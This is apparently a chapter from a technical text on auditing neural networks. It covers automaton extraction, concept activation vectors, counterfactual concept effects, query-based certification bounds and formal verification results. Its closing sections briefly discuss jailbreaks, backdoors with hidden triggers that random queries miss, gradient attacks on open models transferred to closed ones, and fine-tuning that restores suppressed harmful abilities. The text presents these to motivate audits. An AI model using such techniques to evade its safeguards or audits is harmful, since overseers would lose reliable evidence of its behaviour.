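In *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, da Silva and Yovine (2026) set the sample size for the $i$-th equivalence check at

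$$n(i)=\frac1\varepsilon\left(\ln\frac1\delta+i\ln2\right).$$

If the search stops, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the resulting automaton disagrees with the network on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. This makes it probably approximately correct in the sense already given for extracted decision trees. Every check gives a bad automaton another chance to pass by luck, so the term $i\ln2$ halves the permitted chance of error each time to keep the total below $\delta$. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.05, the first check takes 74 inputs and the tenth takes 199, compared with 59 for a single rule fixed in advance.

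As before, the bound limits only the average error, so the errors may all fall on one unusual kind of string. The guarantee holds for any automaton that passes the check, even if the network doesn't behave like an automaton. In that case, though, L\* may have to add a very large number of states before one passes.

The spectral explainer's guarantee is also of this type, but here "approximately correct" means that the chosen features are nearly as good as the best set of that size, which may still describe the model poorly. For an automaton, it means close agreement with the network, which is much more useful to an auditor.

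The value of this agreement depends on which strings the investigator samples. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise simple email addresses written with 38 characters. Only about one random string in 850,000 ends in a permitted domain, so an automaton that rejects everything would almost certainly agree with a perfect email checker on every string in a random test. The trained network classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly but was still far from perfect. Searching its hidden states revealed within seconds that it accepted the invalid address "25.net", whereas random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

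In another test, two networks had learned to recognise balanced parentheses. Random sampling produced automata that handled only two levels of nesting for one network and three for the other, while the automata from the hidden-state search handled eight for both. The sampled automata agreed with their networks on 87.1% and 94.2% of the training strings, compared with 99.98% for those from the hidden-state search. An auditor who can only query a network should therefore sample strings like those it will receive in use, and slightly altered versions of them, as well as uniformly random ones.

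Some networks have no small automaton that describes them. The hidden-state method recovered the correct automaton for each of seven small benchmark languages in under two seconds. For the email network, however, the automaton had reached 134 states when time ran out, and its accuracy on the training strings was close to random.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, don't carry a single hidden state from symbol to symbol, so a search designed for recurrent networks can't be applied to them directly. Sampling works on any network that accepts or rejects strings. In a paper on work in progress, Da Silva and Yovine adapt an earlier method that learns grammars with nested structure, such as matching brackets, which finite automata can handle only to a limited depth. The earlier method checked equivalence by searching a recurrent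 network's internal state. They replace that search with sampling, which makes the method fully black-box and lets it work on transformers too.

Da Silva and Yovine's main finding concerns strings with unmatched brackets. The earlier method assumed that the network rejects all of these strings, and recorded "reject" without querying it. Da Silva and Yovine do query the network on them. If it accepts even one, that proves it doesn't follow any grammar of the assumed kind. Finding no accepted string is weaker evidence that it does, because the strings that come up during learning are not a random sample.

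For one transformer trained on balanced brackets, the earlier method produced a tree automaton with two states, while the new method produced one with 53 states and 259 transitions. A tree automaton reads the nested structure of a string instead of going from left to right. On all 18 networks and artificial targets that da Silva and Yovine tested, the two methods' grammars agreed on every well-formed case in a random sample of 2,000 trees. The new automaton's extra states describe what the transformer does with unmatched brackets.

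An auditor using only the earlier method, with sampling added, would have reported the two-state automaton with a valid bound. But the bound would have counted every string with unmatched brackets as rejected, even if the transformer accepted it. The 53-state automaton describes the transformer more accurately, although few people could read it.

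## What does testing a network with human concepts show?

A 53-state automaton is hard to read because of its size, but a short explanation can be just as hard to read if its terms mean nothing to people. The explanations described so far mostly use the network's own inputs as their terms. This works for a loan form, because people already talk about "low debt", but it works badly for photographs. A pixel that shows a stripe in one picture of a zebra may show sky in another, so no pixel means the same thing across all zebra pictures. This is probably one reason why FidexGlo needed about 6,000 rules for handwritten digits.

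Tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads, have a milder form of the same problem. A restaurant review can complain about the service without using the word "service", and the word "cold" can describe soup, beer or a waiter.

A feature attribution for a photograph highlights pixels or patches, and someone has to look at many such pictures to guess what the highlighted parts have in common. People usually want to ask about concepts instead, which are properties they can name, such as stripes or good service. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives examples of these questions, including whether a concept mattered at all and which of two concepts mattered more.

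### Turning a concept into a direction

The best-known method for answering these questions is testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To test whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras, an investigator takes these steps:

1. Collect photographs of striped things, and a second set of random photographs.
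2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one chosen layer $l$. Write $f_l(x)$ for the activations that input $x$ produces there.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier's boundary is flat, and the vector at right angles to it, pointing towards the striped examples, is the concept activation vector $v_C^l$.
4. For each zebra photograph, calculate how fast the network's zebra score rises as the activations move in the direction of $v_C^l$.
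5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which the score rises.
6. Repeat all this with new random photographs, typically 500 times, and test whether the average result differs from 0.5.

Step 4 uses a directional derivative. If $h_{l,k}$ is the part of the network that turns the activations at layer $l$ into a score for class $k$, the sensitivity of input $x$ to concept $C$ is

$$S_{C,k,l}(x)=\nabla h_{l,k}\bigl(f_l(x)\bigr)\cdot v_C^l,$$

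and the TCAV score for the set $X_k$ of inputs in class $k$ is

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l}=\frac{\bigl|\{x\in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x)>0\}\bigr|}{|X_k|}.$$

Suppose the investigator has 200 zebra photographs, and the sensitivity is positive for 160 of them. The score is then 160/200, or 0.8.

The score does not depend on the size of each sensitivity. If the 160 positive sensitivities were all 0.001 and the 40 negative ones were all −5, the score would still be 0.8, although the average sensitivity would be about −1. Kim and colleagues mention that a different measure could include the sizes.

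The test in step 6 guards against meaningless directions, because any two sets of pictures produce a vector, even if both are random. It can't show that an effect is large. For example, if the scores of 500 runs have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 differs significantly from 0.5. Only the random photographs change between runs, so the test also doesn't detect a badly chosen set of striped photographs.

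TCAV gives a quantitative result for a whole class, and anyone who knows what stripes are can understand it. But it is not model-agnostic, because step 2 needs the network's activations and step 4 needs its gradients.

### The original experiments

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although neither network's class labels included gender. Thirty pictures of each concept from an image search were enough to show that arms mattered more for dumbbells than the other concepts tested. The significance test removed a misleadingly high score for dots in the zebra class at one layer.

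Many of these scores are relative to the counterexamples the investigator chooses. To get the direction for stripes, for example, an investigator can use pictures of dots and meshes as counterexamples instead of random photographs. A high score then means that the network's zebra output responds to stripes as opposed to those textures.

In a more controlled experiment, the researchers wrote captions onto photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks on versions of the data that differed in how often a random word replaced the correct caption. A network that relies on captions should do badly on photographs without them, so accuracy on such photographs gave an approximate measure of that reliance to compare with the TCAV scores. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the TCAV scores matched this. For cucumbers, the TCAV score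 for the picture and the accuracy without captions both rose as the captions became less reliable.

The researchers also showed 50 people saliency maps for two of these networks. These maps mark the pixels that matter most for one prediction. People identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. The comparison with TCAV is somewhat unequal, because the researchers checked TCAV's scores against the correct answer themselves but judged the maps by what other people concluded from them.

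The last experiment tested a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs doctors look for. For grade 1, it also gave a fairly high score to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2. The network often misclassified grade 1 as grade 2, and the score suggested why. A doctor who saw the result said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight at grade 1.

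### Different layers, different answers

An investigator has to choose which layer to test, and the choice can reverse the conclusion. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) built Elements, a set of artificial pictures in which they control the colour, texture and position of every shape. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next. The linear classifiers recognised the shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer, so poor recognition doesn't explain the contradiction.

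Nicolson and colleagues also proved that two vectors at different layers can have exactly the same effect only if the part of the network between them is a linear function plus a periodic one that repeats along the first vector. A trained network is unlikely to have this form, so TCAV tests a slightly different version of the concept at each layer.

To measure how often this matters, they compared the score at each layer with the average score of vectors trained on random pictures. They then calculated

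$$\bigl|\,2\times(\text{share of layers above the random average})-1\,\bigr|,$$

which is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the influence and 0 if they split evenly. The average was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. So on average more than nine layers in ten agreed. But 23% of the combinations of concept and class for Elements, and 14% for ImageNet, scored 0.5 or less, which means that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. The recommended remedy is to test several layers. That reveals a contradiction but doesn't settle it, because nothing in the method determines which layer to believe.

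### What else a direction can represent

A concept vector is named after the pictures used to produce it, but it may represent something else those pictures share. When Kim and colleagues sorted photographs of stripes by similarity to the concept "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes.

Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement, and they produced it deliberately by making a version of Elements in which only triangles could be red. A network trained on it correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle, so it probably didn't need red to recognise them. Yet red had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", because the direction for red had become similar to the direction for triangles. Position can also become part of a concept, so if all the example pictures have their stripes on the left, the vector represents stripes on the left.

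The small loan network shows how this can happen. Its output is a weighted sum of two hidden units, so all its nonlinear steps come before the layer under test. One simple way to get a concept vector is to subtract the average activations of the random examples from those of the concept examples. For a network of this form, the sensitivity is then the same for every applicant. It equals the average output for the concept examples minus that for the random ones, times a positive constant. The TCAV score is therefore 1 if the model approves the concept examples more often than the random ones, and 0 otherwise.

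That comparison measures a correlation. In the pool where low debt and long history always occur together, a lender who looks only at credit history approves all the low-debt examples, because they have long histories, but only some of the random ones. Low debt therefore gets a TCAV score of 1. Anyone could calculate this score by querying the lender, so white-box access adds nothing in this case. At earlier layers of a deeper network, the equation no longer holds exactly, but the concept vector still comes from the same correlated examples.

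Nicolson and colleagues recommend checking whether the vectors of related concepts point in unexpectedly similar directions. They tried this on a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, using concepts labelled by dermatologists. With random photographs as counterexamples, the linear classifiers recognised the medical concepts only 50% to 65% of the time, which is close to guessing. When the counterexamples were instead photographs without the concept, accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%. But the vectors of some opposites, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, then became more similar to each other than to those of other concepts, probably because they had the same counterexamples.

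The TCAV scores did not reveal this. They were consistent across many layers, and irregular features had high scores for malignant cases, as a dermatologist would expect. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless concluded that neither set of medical vectors could produce meaningful scores. The linear classifiers were accurate for rulers, which sometimes appear in such photographs and might mislead the network. But the rulers' influence was positive at one layer and negative at another, even though the accuracies of the two classifiers differed by less than a percentage point. Randomly flipping the example pictures to remove any bias in position made the classifiers more accurate and more of the scores significant, but the results were still inconclusive. The proposed checks therefore mainly help in deciding when to discard a TCAV score.

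### More random pictures do not always help

The choice of random examples is another source of error. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that a score may be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They proved that, for $N$ random examples and a fixed set of concept examples, the variance of the concept vector shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. The proof assumes, among other things, that the vector approaches a fixed limit as $N$ grows. Experiments with images, tables, text and image-text combinations agreed with the prediction.

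However, the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling. The score depends only on the sign of each input's sensitivity, and even a tiny remaining error in the vector can flip that sign when the sensitivity is close to zero.

Income in the loan model is an extreme case. The model approves half of the high-income applicants, so by the equation for the loan network, the TCAV score for high income is 1 if the model approves fewer than half of the random applicants and 0 otherwise. A bigger random sample brings the approval rate closer to half, but the rate still falls below half about as often as above it, so the score remains about equally likely to be 0 or 1.

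The remedy that works is to average over independent runs, as Kim and colleagues had already recommended. If a single score has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $s$ scores has variance $\sigma^2/s$. For the income concept, 100 runs would give an average near 0.5 with a standard error of 0.05. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore advise splitting a fixed number of random examples into many modest-sized runs. One large sample is better for people who need the vector itself, for example to push a language model's internal state towards honesty.

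Averaging removes only the noise, so the average of 0.5 for income still hides income's interactions with debt and history, just as its SHAP score of 0 did.

### Concepts nobody thought to test

TCAV tests only the concepts that someone supplies, so a list of high scores doesn't show whether the list is complete. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh et al., 2019) measures this with a completeness score. In outline, the method keeps only an input's concept values, translates them back into the network's internal features as well as possible, and counts how often the network still gives the right answer.

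*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) gives a simpler formula for the main part of this score when there is one yes/no concept $c$ and the model $f$ answers +1 or −1:

$$\frac12+\frac12\sum_{\ell=\pm1}\bigl|\mathbb E[f(x)\mid c(x)=\ell]\bigr|\,\Pr[c(x)=\ell].$$

This measure is the fidelity of the best rule that uses only the concept, so for the loan model it is again 0.75 for debt or history and 0.5 for income. Computing it requires no training, only queries to the network and inputs that someone has labelled with the concept.

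The same idea works for several concepts together. Debt and history have a joint completeness of 0.75, so an auditor who never thought of income can tell that something is missing, but not what it is. ConceptSHAP, also from Yeh and colleagues, uses the Shapley formula to divide completeness among the concepts. If we treat the three loan questions as concepts and measure completeness as the best rule's fidelity, the gain from 0.5 to 1 divides into 0.208 each for debt and history and 0.083 for income.

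A list of concepts can be complete without being the list that the network uses. Completeness has the same weaknesses as the relevance of a set of features. One concept can replace another that always occurs with it, and a long list can look complete on a small data set even if its concepts have nothing to do with the network.

### Changing the concept and watching the output

The obvious way to separate two concepts that occur together is to change one and leave the other alone. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define a concept's effect as

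$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C,f)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(x)\mid do(C=1)\bigr]-\mathbb E\bigl[f(x)\mid do(C=0)\bigr].$$

The notation $do(C=1)$ means that someone makes the concept present, whereas ordinary conditioning selects inputs in which it is already present. This measure is quantitative and global, and it treats the network as a black box. For the loan model, it equals the average change that partial dependence gives, which is 1 for debt, 1 for history and 0 for income.

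Goyal and colleagues tested it on pictures of a single coloured bar, which a network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. Because they drew the pictures themselves, they could change a bar's colour and nothing else. In one version, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical bars were red. The network learned to ignore colour, so the true effect was zero, but TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0. In other versions colour did influence the network:

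| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect of colour | TCAV score | Difference in average output | Estimate from generated pairs | Estimate from altered test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

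A TCAV score is a share of inputs, and its neutral value is 0.5, so a score of 0.96 is not wrong just because it differs from 0.39. The serious error is in the first row, where the score is 0.76 although colour has no effect.

The estimates in the last two columns are for cases where nobody can redraw the picture. Goyal and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, which generates pictures from a list of hidden numbers plus labels for the class and the concept. The first estimate compares two generated pictures that differ only in the concept label. The second compares a real test picture with a generated version in which the concept is changed. The first was close to the true effect in every row, while the second missed nearly all of the effect in the last row. Results were similar for photographs of rooms with an object pasted in, when the object strongly predicted the type of room.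 In one version, the true effect was 0.694, the first estimate was 0.651 and the second was 0.345.

These estimates require only query access to the network under study, but training the generator requires pictures that someone has labelled with the concept. For some tests, Goyal and colleagues used the network's own training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

The true effects were unknown for real photographs of faces. The researchers therefore compared their estimates of how blonde hair affects a classifier of men and women with results from another image generator, StarGAN. The estimates agreed well, but both generators could be wrong in the same way.

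### Concept tests on text

Texts are easier to edit than photographs. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to rewrite restaurant reviews as if one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) had been different. Each aspect could be positive, negative or absent. The resulting collection has 15,089 texts, built from 2,299 original reviews. Five other people labelled the aspects of each text and rated it overall.

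With an original review $x$ and its rewritten version $x'$, the effect of the change on a model takes two queries to measure:

$$\text{effect on this review}=f(x')-f(x).$$

This gives a local explanation, and averaging over many reviews gives a global one. Abraham and colleagues checked whether other explanation methods predict the differences correctly.

They describe all of the methods they compared as model-agnostic, by which they mean that the explanation is separate from the model. Under the stricter definition that only queries are allowed, several of these methods don't qualify:

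| Method | What it does | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate counterfactual | Compares the review with a real one that has the desired aspects | Queries |
| S-Learner | Fits a simple model that predicts the output from the aspects, then changes one aspect | Queries |
| TCAV, adapted to single reviews | Measures sensitivity along a concept direction | Weights |
| ConceptSHAP | Divides up completeness | Weights |
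| CausaLM | Trains a version of the model whose internal representation omits the concept | Training procedure |

Most of the methods failed to beat a simple baseline like the one in the first row of the table, which needs no access to the model's internals. So having that access didn't guarantee a better answer to this question. The result doesn't directly discredit TCAV's class-wide score, because Abraham and colleagues had to change TCAV to get a prediction for each review.

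Writing new reviews by hand is expensive, so in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) had a language model write them. Their prompt names the concept to change and lists other concepts to keep the same. They estimated how 24 changes affected five models. Each of four aspects had three possible values, which allows six changes per aspect. Two of the five were large language models with billions of parameters that classified reviews without special training. Gat and colleagues report that the generated texts gave strong explanations for models they could only query.

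Because generating a new text for every explanation is slow, they also trained a system that finds an existing text to use as the changed version. It is up to 1,000 times faster than generating one and did better than the other matching methods they tried. Averaging over several matches or several generated texts improved every method.

Gat and colleagues call an explanation method order-faithful if it ranks one change above another exactly when the first has the larger true effect. They also prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are order-faithful on average, provided that the model's predictions for the approximate texts match, on average, its predictions for perfect ones. The theorem doesn't establish whether a particular language model's rewrites meet that condition. A method that uses only observed data can always fail, because some hidden factor could produce the same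 data while reversing the true order.

TCAV also works on language models whose weights are available. Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments on movie reviews included SmolLM2, a small open model, and used lists of positive, negative and neutral adjectives as the concepts. If a model is available only through its maker's service, investigators have to edit the text instead.

### When an edit changes more than one thing

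Suppose a lender's network reads letters from applicants and approves whoever has a long credit history. An auditor has a language model rewrite letters that report high debt so that they report low debt. In a tenth of the letters, the rewrite also turns a short history into a long one, perhaps because financially careful people tend to have both low debt and a long history. Each of these rewrites changes the decision from −1 (reject) to +1 (approve). The measured effect of debt, averaged over all the letters, is 0.2, although the network does not use debt.

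More queries don't correct this error. For a model that outputs a probability, about 3,000 independently drawn pairs of texts are enough to measure the average change in output to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. But that average includes the effects of any unintended changes the language model made when editing the texts.

Researchers can check the edits directly. Abraham and colleagues had people label every aspect of each rewritten review, which shows whether an edit changed anything other than the intended aspect. Goyal and colleagues suggest two tests of a generator, and both also work for text. The first changes something that must matter, such as the class itself, and should produce a large effect. The second changes a meaningless, randomly assigned label and should produce no effect. When they tried the second test on coloured digits, the effect was 0.003. Failing either test is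 good evidence against the generator, but passing both doesn't prove that its other edits change only what they are meant to.

Sometimes changing one concept should also change another, so the auditor has to decide whether to measure the direct or the total effect. Suppose a hiring model screens CVs, and women in the data are more likely to report a career break. An edit that changes only the applicant's gender measures the direct effect of gender. An edit that also adds or removes career breaks in line with the data measures the total effect. Gender could have no direct effect on the model's output but a large total effect.

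Gat and colleagues handle this with a causal graph, a diagram of which concepts influence which others. The graph determines which concepts the rewrite must hold fixed and which may change as a consequence. Drawing it requires knowledge about applicants or restaurants that querying the model cannot provide. Whatever the graph looks like, some concepts cannot be changed separately because they exclude each other, as when a green bar cannot become red and stay green.

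*LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for concept explanations of language models, goes further than a diagram by using a structural causal model, which specifies how each concept depends on the others and how the text depends on all of them. When an investigator changes one concept, the concepts that depend on it change too, and the new text reflects all these changes. The investigator then records the language model's prediction for the new text. Because the causal model specifies which concepts should change, the benchmark can separate errors in an explanation from errors in an edit. Nobody has the full causal model for ordinary letters and CVs, so an auditor who reports a concept's effect using such texts should also report how often the edits changed something else.

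## What can queries certify, and what requires access to the weights?

An auditor who reports how often an edit goes wrong, or how often a rule disagrees with a network, is estimating a proportion from a sample. The number of queries needed follows from elementary probability and does not depend on the size of the network.

### How many queries a claim needs

The calculation that gave 59 queries for a failure rate of 5% works for any rate $\varepsilon$. An auditor who fixes a rule in advance and sees no failures in $n$ independent queries can exclude a failure rate of $\varepsilon$ or more, with 95% confidence, once

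$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\le 0.05,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

For a failure rate of 1% this gives 299 queries. As a rule of thumb, $n$ is about $3/\varepsilon$.

This formula no longer applies after even one failure, so the auditor has to estimate the failure rate instead. Hoeffding's inequality shows that the rate observed in $n$ independent queries is off by $t$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this bound to 5% gives $n\ge\ln 40/(2t^2)$, or 4,612 queries for a margin of two percentage points.

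| Claim, at 95% confidence | Queries |
|---|---|
| Failure rate below 1%, after no failures | 299 |
| Failure rate below 0.1%, after no failures | 2,995 |
| Failure rate below one in a million, after no failures | about 3 million |
| Fidelity of one rule, to within 2 points | 4,612 |
| Fidelity of one rule, to within 1 point | 18,445 |
| Fidelity of 1,000 rules on the same sample, each to within 2 points | 13,246 |

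Halving an estimate's margin of error requires four times as many queries, but halving the failure rate that can be ruled out requires only twice as many. When fidelity is close to 100%, Hoeffding's bound gives wider intervals than exact binomial methods do.

### Why a chosen rule needs fresh queries

The figure of 4,612 queries applies to a rule the auditor chose before seeing the answers. Suppose instead the auditor compares 1,000 unrelated rules, each of which agrees with the model exactly half the time. On 100 queries, the best of them will typically score about 66%. On 4,612 queries, the best will still typically score just over 52%, which is outside the two-point margin.

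To keep the margin valid for all 1,000 rules at once, the auditor divides the permitted 5% chance of error among them. The auditor then needs $\ln 40{,}000/(2t^2)$ queries, or 13,246, which is less than three times the number needed for one rule.

This works only if the list of candidates is complete before the queries begin. A greedy tree learner builds its rule in response to the answers, so the list must include every tree it could have returned. There are about 4 trillion full trees of depth three on 30 yes/no features, and covering them all takes about 41,000 queries. An auditor can more easily find a rule by any method and then test it on 4,612 new queries. If the auditor revises the rule after seeing the result, the revised rule needs a fresh sample of queries and its own share of the permitted error.

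### Behaviour too rare to sample

If a network misbehaves on one input in a million, 100,000 random queries will miss the problem about 90% of the time, because $0.999999^{100{,}000}\approx 0.905$. If a service used the network on ten million inputs a day from the same distribution, the network would misbehave about ten times a day.

Choosing queries cleverly helps only if the network's outputs on other inputs hint at where it misbehaves. Suppose a lender's form has 30 yes/no questions, and its network follows the loan rule except for one secret combination of answers, where it reverses the decision. Its decisions on the other combinations give no hint of which one is the exception. If every combination is equally likely to be the secret one, finding it with 95% probability takes about a billion queries.

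The same reasoning shows why no finite sample can prove a claim about every input in a large domain. Some input always remains untested, and another model could give the same answers to all the auditor's queries but behave differently on that input. The auditor cannot rule out that second model without an assumption about the model being tested, such as the limit on steepness that Bilodeau and colleagues used. Casper and colleagues report that, in practice, query-based tests have been unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour).

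### When the applicants change

A certificate based on sampling applies to one reference distribution. If that distribution changes but no kind of applicant becomes more than $w$ times as common, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of $w$. In the pool where 90% of applicants have high incomes, the rule "approve whoever has low debt" fails for 5% of applicants, all of them low earners. If the share of low earners rises from 10% to 90%, $w$ is 9 and the failure rate rises to 45%, the highest the bound allows.

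That bound doesn't help with applicants of a kind the old pool never contained. If they make up 3% of the new pool and the rest are distributed as before, a certified failure rate of at most 1% becomes at most 4%. Importance scores are also averages, so they can rise or fall when the pool changes. Income's scrambling score, for example, was 25% when all rows were equally likely and 0% in the pool where debt and history always agree.

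A proof that covers every input in a region holds for any distribution of inputs. For example, the loan model's rule "Anyone with high income and low debt gets approval" stays true when the mix of applicants changes, though its coverage rises from 25% when all rows are equally likely to 45% when 90% of applicants have high incomes. A counterexample also remains valid, although it may become more or less common. Retraining the network can invalidate all of these results.

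### Proving a claim from the weights

With white-box access, an auditor can prove claims about infinitely many inputs without sampling any of them. One method, bound propagation, calculates the range of values that each part of the network can take. The small loan network computes

$$2\max(0,\,h+d-1)+2\max(0,\,c-h)-1.$$

To prove that the network approves everyone with high income and low debt, we set $h=d=1$ and let $c$ be anything between 0 and 1. The first maximum is then 1, and the second is 0 because $c-1$ is never positive, so the output is 1 for every value of $c$.

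The claim that low debt and a long history guarantee approval is harder to prove. With $d=c=1$, the first maximum equals $h$ and the second equals $1-h$, so each lies between 0 and 1. Combining these ranges gives an output between −1 and 3, which neither proves nor disproves the claim, because the calculation does not account for one maximum rising as the other falls.

The verifier can recover it in two ways. It can split the range of $h$ into four equal pieces and repeat the calculation on each, which gives an output of at least 0.5 on every piece and so proves the claim. Or it can keep the formulas $h$ and $1-h$ instead of their ranges, which gives an output of $2h+2(1-h)-1=1$ for every $h$.

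Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best-performing tools combine both ideas. They bound the network's output with linear formulas and, where the bounds are too loose, split the problem into cases, such as a hidden unit being active or inactive. Some also pass small networks to a general-purpose optimisation solver. The procedure ends with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout. A network with 300 hidden units has up to $2^{300}$ combinations of active and inactive units, so the running time depends on how many combinations the bounds can rule out at once.

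### Explanations that are provably sufficient

A verifier can also produce a local explanation. A strict sufficient reason is the same kind of claim, because it must hold for every value of the features it leaves free. To find one, an auditor can start with all features fixed and free them one at a time, using the verifier after each step to check whether the output can now change. If it can, the auditor fixes that feature again.

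For the applicant with three "yes" answers, we can free history first, but then we can free neither debt nor income, so the explanation is "high income and low debt". If we free income first instead, the explanation is "low debt and long history". These are the same two anchors as before, but their precision is now proved rather than estimated.

Each feature needs only one test, because freeing more features cannot restore a guarantee that has failed. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, so at 100 seconds per test the search would take about three and a half days. If a test times out, the auditor can leave that feature fixed. The explanation is still provably sufficient but may be longer than necessary.

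### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The 2026 competition had 13 tools from 11 teams and 24 sets of problems in its main track. A year earlier, there were 8 teams and 16 sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 claims, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

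| Networks | Weights | Time limit per claim | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs, with weights mostly limited to ±1 | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 480 seconds | 36 of 45 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
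| VGGNet-16, for photographs | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

A network's number of weights is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner had no trouble with the largest network but often had trouble with transformers a tiny fraction of its size, partly because the organisers of the transformer test had removed the easy cases. For the traffic-sign networks, all 36 results were counterexamples rather than proofs. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer claims, but this result needs caution because the test also left out claims with known counterexamples, which would have exposed a faulty proof.

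Longer time limits do not eliminate timeouts. In a separate test of six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 claims. It timed out on 2,994 claims (5%) overall and on 14% for the worst network.

Most of the image claims cover a very small region. For the transformers, the claim is that the predicted class stays the same if no colour value in one photograph changes by more than one brightness step. A sufficient reason that lets some pixels take any value covers a far larger region, so proving it may be much harder than these results suggest.

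When a network has few inputs, proofs can cover its behaviour everywhere. In one set of 12 problems, the winner settled every safety condition for control systems with two to six inputs, over all states within fixed limits. The sentence classifiers, by contrast, take lists of 30 numbers that another model computes from a sentence, and each claim covers only a box around the lists for several paraphrases. A proof about the box doesn't cover a paraphrase whose list falls outside it.

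A proof also depends on the software that produced it. The organisers check counterexamples by running the network, but the tools do not yet have to supply proofs that others can check. Floating-point rounding can change the answer for inputs very close to a decision boundary. Stony Brook University's Vibecheck, built in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, came second with no penalised answers. The lack of penalties is encouraging, but it is not an independent check of the tool's 1,947 proofs.

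IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends mathematical proof for the most demanding systems. But Zhang and Li (2019) pointed out in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* that the version then in force did not cover control software based on neural networks.

### Do auditors need the weights?

The competition also allows a rough comparison between querying a network and using its gradients to look for violations. SobolBox treats the network as a black box, while SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, follows gradients. Both ran on the same type of machine. For the sentence classifiers, SuperSimple found counterexamples to all 662 false claims, while SobolBox found them for only 203. For the aircraft networks, SobolBox did slightly better, finding 42 of 47 to SuperSimple's 38.

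SobolBox also reports a claim as true if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Its developer acknowledges that this is not a proof. It answered all 21 problems on a set of image-generating networks, and the organisers penalised two of the answers.

Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need more than queries, partly because gradients make it easier to search for inputs that cause a model to fail. Gradients show directly which small change to an image will affect the output most, whereas an auditor without them has to estimate this from many queries. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who used gradients to attack an open model and then tried the same prompts on the closed ones. Casper and colleagues concede that query-based attacks can compete with gradient-based ones on language models, because text can't change in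 arbitrarily small steps.

Their other reasons concern facts that queries may not reveal at all. If a chatbot refuses a request, an auditor can't tell whether the model itself refused or a separate filter blocked the request. Further training on a few examples can bring back harmful abilities that earlier training had suppressed, and an auditor can test for this only with permission to train the model. Training data and internal test results also help auditors decide what to look for.

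Casper and colleagues illustrate the value of internal evidence by asking whether a model adapts its answers to a user's politics. Examples of neutral answers are weak evidence that it never does. It would be stronger evidence if a classifier trained on the model's activations could not tell conservative users from liberal ones, although a different classifier might succeed.

They also write that black-box methods can only show that failures exist. This is right for claims about every input but too strong for claims about rates, since 299 queries without a failure do put a limit on how common failures are likely to be. Access to the weights doesn't guarantee a proof either. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that thorough analysis of large networks' mechanisms is an unsolved problem, and the competition's verifiers work on networks far smaller than today's leading language models. For those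 models, white-box access currently seems to help mainly by allowing better search and providing additional kinds of evidence.

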